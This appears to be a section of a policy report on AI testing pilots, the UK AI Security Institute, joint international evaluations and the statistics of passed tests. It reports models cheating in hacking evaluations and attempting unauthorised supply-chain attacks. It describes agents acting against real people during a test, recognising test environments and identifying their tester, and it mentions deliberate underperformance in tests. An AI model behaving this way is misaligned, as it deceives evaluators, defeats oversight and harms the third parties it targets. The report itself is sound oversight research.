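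Defenders of confidentiality reply that it brings in companies that would otherwise stay away. Suppose 20 companies would join a confidential scheme but only five would join one that sends results to the regulator. If 40% of participants find and fix a serious fault, the confidential scheme improves eight products and the other improves two. This is a good argument for confidentiality if the aim is to improve participants' products, but a weaker one if the aim is to prepare a rule for everyone else, because the regulator learns little about the faults in those eight products.

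The reply also depends on how many companies would stay away because of disclosure. The British and Norwegian data-protection sandboxes publish reports on their projects, yet both attracted far more applicants than they had places. The authorities offered valuable legal advice in return, so a scheme that offers only testing might lose more applicants.

An intermediary could reduce the conflict. Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation workers have sent confidential safety reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing what it learns with the aviation regulator. AI testing firms could similarly report the number and type of failures they find to a public body without naming the products. Officials would have comparable evidence, though they still couldn't order a particular company to fix its chatbot.

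### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain has built up its capacity in a permanent organisation, the AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. The financial sandboxes in the World Bank's 2019 survey had far fewer resources. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October.

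Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release and with bringing skilled people into government despite paying less than the private sector. Other safety organisations use its testing software, so some of its improvements in testing methods have spread beyond Britain.

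The institute had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Until then it had mostly shared its results with the government and AI companies. It published much more in 2026. Among the findings that the AI Security Institute reported that year:

- Models cheated in all of the institute's evaluations of hacking ability.
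- Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.
- In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Ministers have acted on some of the evidence. In *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, Jarvis (2026), Britain's security minister, cited the institute's tests of Anthropic's Mythos when warning companies that AI could now do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. A company that strengthened its defences after reading the letter would have become safer without any new rule, but nothing in the voluntary arrangement required it to.

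The institute's access to models is much less secure than its funding. The extra £120 million can pay for engineers and computers, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

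*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in British law that include the lack of statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous activity. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had defended voluntary testing without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

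Testing dangerous systems can also be dangerous. During what the institute called a routine test of hacking skills in 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute disclosed the incident, changed its security and investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. A government that starts its own pilot with frontier systems needs engineers to contain them as well as test them.

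### When testers disagree

The institute also belongs to an international network with nine other members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The members ran three joint exercises between late 2024 and mid-2025. The organisers wanted to improve testing methods and did not try to certify any model as safe.

| Results published | Systems | Tasks | Largest reported disagreement |
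|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading, and knowledge questions in 14 languages | 9 percentage points between two institutes' scores |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking tasks | Human and AI graders differed on 19% of answers in one language |
| July 2025 | Two models acting as agents, and two open models for hacking | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking tasks | Human and AI graders differed on 41% of tasks in one language |

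The first exercise showed how easily two competent teams can get different scores for the same model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore's team initially measured 89.9% on school maths problems, while the American team measured 96.4%. The teams compared their code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers differently. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

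Correcting the code could not resolve a larger difference on a reading test. The American team scored the model at 82.7%, Singapore at 77.5% and Britain at 73.3%. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving their instructions. If a law required extra safeguards for models that scored above 80%, this model would need them under the American test but not the others. For a dangerous skill, the higher score is usually more relevant, since a determined criminal would also look for better instructions.

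In the second exercise, the institutes had to judge whether answers were harmful. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Another AI model judged the answers, and human reviewers then checked its verdicts. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewers and the model disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu.

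The AI grader often approved an answer because it began with a warning. For example, when a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair, the model explained the requirements for the sample and recommended legal advice. The AI grader accepted this answer, but a human reviewer rejected it because the details encouraged the test. Reviewers also had to account for local law. Canada's team noted that the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired there, so a prompt meant to test for copyright violations did not involve one in Canada.

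The third exercise was harder to grade because the agents could use tools, such as a program for sending emails. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that one agent passed 46% of tasks on average and the other 23%. These figures partly measure competence, since an agent could fail by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to complete it. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in such execution failures. A pass rate of 23% therefore doesn't mean that the agent did something dangerous in the other 77% of cases.

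The testers also gave each of two models ten attempts at every hacking task. On one set of 79 tasks, one model solved 49% of the tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so on 57%. A regulator that ran each task once could easily miss an ability that an attacker would find by trying again.

Testing methods can also become outdated quickly. In the 2025 exercise, doubling one model's computing allowance on the harder tasks barely improved its results. But by July 2026 the British institute was warning that low-budget tests could underestimate a model's hacking ability, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A regulator that had written the 2025 spending limit into a rule could now get a misleadingly low score.

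That month the network also completed its first guide for outside testers. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep useful records. The joint exercises had run into most of these problems, so they probably influenced the advice. France's institute separately recommended identifying which decision a test should inform before running it. Pilots often skip this step because their organisers don't yet know what rule they want.

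### What a passed test proves

A passed test puts an upper limit on how often a system is likely to fail. Suppose a chatbot has the same chance *p* of giving a dangerous answer in every conversation, and one conversation doesn't affect another. The chance of no dangerous answers in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

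A chatbot that passes 300 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1%. If customers hold 100,000 conversations with it each month, it would fail about 1,000 times a month.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Possible failures in 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 10 |

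The chatbot's true failure rate might be close to zero, well below the 1% bound, but 300 trials are too few to show it. Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on the type of failure, since a bank might tolerate giving out slightly outdated opening hours 1,000 times but a hospital could not tolerate 1,000 wrong doses.

If the chatbot fails once in 300 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 1.6%. The developer may then fix the fault and run the same 300 prompts again. Because the developer already knew what to fix, a perfect second score is much weaker evidence than a perfect first one, so the tester needs new prompts.

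### Why real use may differ from the trials

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real conversations. They may not be independent. If a tester writes ten questions and rewords each one 30 times, the result is 300 prompts but perhaps only ten separate trials. With no failures in ten trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%.

Customers may also use a product in ways the tests didn't cover. Suppose a bank tests its chatbot only in English, but a fifth of its customers write in Tamil, and the chatbot misleads them 5% of the time. Even if the chatbot never fails in English, its failure rate across all customers is 1%.

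Graders can also miss failures. If an AI grader catches only 60% of harmful answers and reports none in 300 trials, the upper bound on the true rate of such answers is about 1.7%. In the international exercises, AI graders were usually more lenient than people, so automated scores probably need this kind of correction.

The average is less useful when attackers are involved, because they can reword a request until something works, while a customer asks only once. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anyone who finds a wording that works can share it.

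The product may also change after the test, for example when a supplier replaces the underlying model or a company lets its chatbot send payments. Tests before release therefore need to be followed by monitoring and retesting. Britain's AI Live Testing partly meets this need by helping firms evaluate systems that are ready for real customers.

#### Models that recognise tests

More trials won't solve the problem if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use. It warned that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

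In Seah and colleagues' exercise, when tested in English, one agent appeared to know that it was in a simulation in at least two of 156 tasks, and the other in at least five. One agent created a fake identity for a US social security application and described its work as an exercise. Unrealistic tools gave away some of the simulations, but not all.

An agent that recognises a test can make the result misleading. It may look more dangerous than it is if it commits fraud because it thinks the victim is imaginary, or safer than it is if it behaves well because it expects to be tested. The formula 3/*n* can't correct for either error, because it is valid only if the agent behaves the same way in the test and in real use.

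Making the test more realistic helps but is difficult. In April 2026 the British institute reported that an agent in a closed test environment had identified the institute by name, despite precautions. The agent had also inferred who was operating it and pieced together some of the institute's recent work.

### Reliable applications and dangerous models

Singapore's assurance scheme tests applications and explicitly excludes the models underneath them, so a good result is weak evidence about the dangers of frontier models. A hospital's summarising tool might pass 3,000 tests because it describes patients' records accurately, but those tests would not show whether the model inside it could help someone attack the hospital's network.

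The two kinds of test also need different amounts of effort. A tester can check a summarising tool by running it on ordinary records and counting mistakes, but testing for a dangerous ability means working as hard as an attacker would, with good instructions, suitable tools and many attempts. If the test finds nothing, that may only mean the tester stopped too soon. An occasional failure may also be tolerable in an office tool, whereas a model that helps one person make a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe the first time.

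Some methods carry over. Singapore used its Moonshot toolkit to run the network's fraud tests, and both kinds of tester now check the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that the network's members agreed that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but had not agreed on how.

### Would participation lead to fewer incidents?

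No study seems to have shown that companies that join a pilot go on to cause fewer incidents. The best studies of the British financial sandbox measured fundraising and company survival. Ahern argues that small-scale tests reduce the risk to consumers, which is plausible during the test because fewer people use the product. But lower risk during the test doesn't show that the product is safer once everyone can use it.

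Many schemes have more applicants than places, which could make a convincing study possible. A regulator would first remove unsuitable applicants, then choose participants from the rest by lottery. Since only chance would separate the applicants selected from those turned away, later differences between the two groups would be much easier to attribute to the pilot. Researchers would follow both groups for two years and count every selected applicant as a participant, including companies that dropped out.

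Evaluators couldn't rely on the companies' own incident reports to judge whether a pilot made AI safer. Participants in a pilot learn to look for failures, so a successful one might increase the number they report. An outside team should test every company's chatbot with the same set of questions the companies haven't seen, and count the customer complaints that an independent body upheld.

The study would need a fairly large pilot. Suppose companies outside the pilot average ten upheld complaints a year, and participation reduces this to seven. If the companies' underlying rates typically vary by about half the average, researchers would need roughly 50 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an effect on rare disasters would require a far larger study.

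A separate experiment could measure whether the pilot had made officials more capable. Researchers would plant faults in several chatbots and compare how well officials from the pilot and similar officials who had not taken part could find them. This would also work for frontier models, for which the lottery is impractical because so few companies build them. In 2025 the British institute ran a similar exercise to compare ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests.
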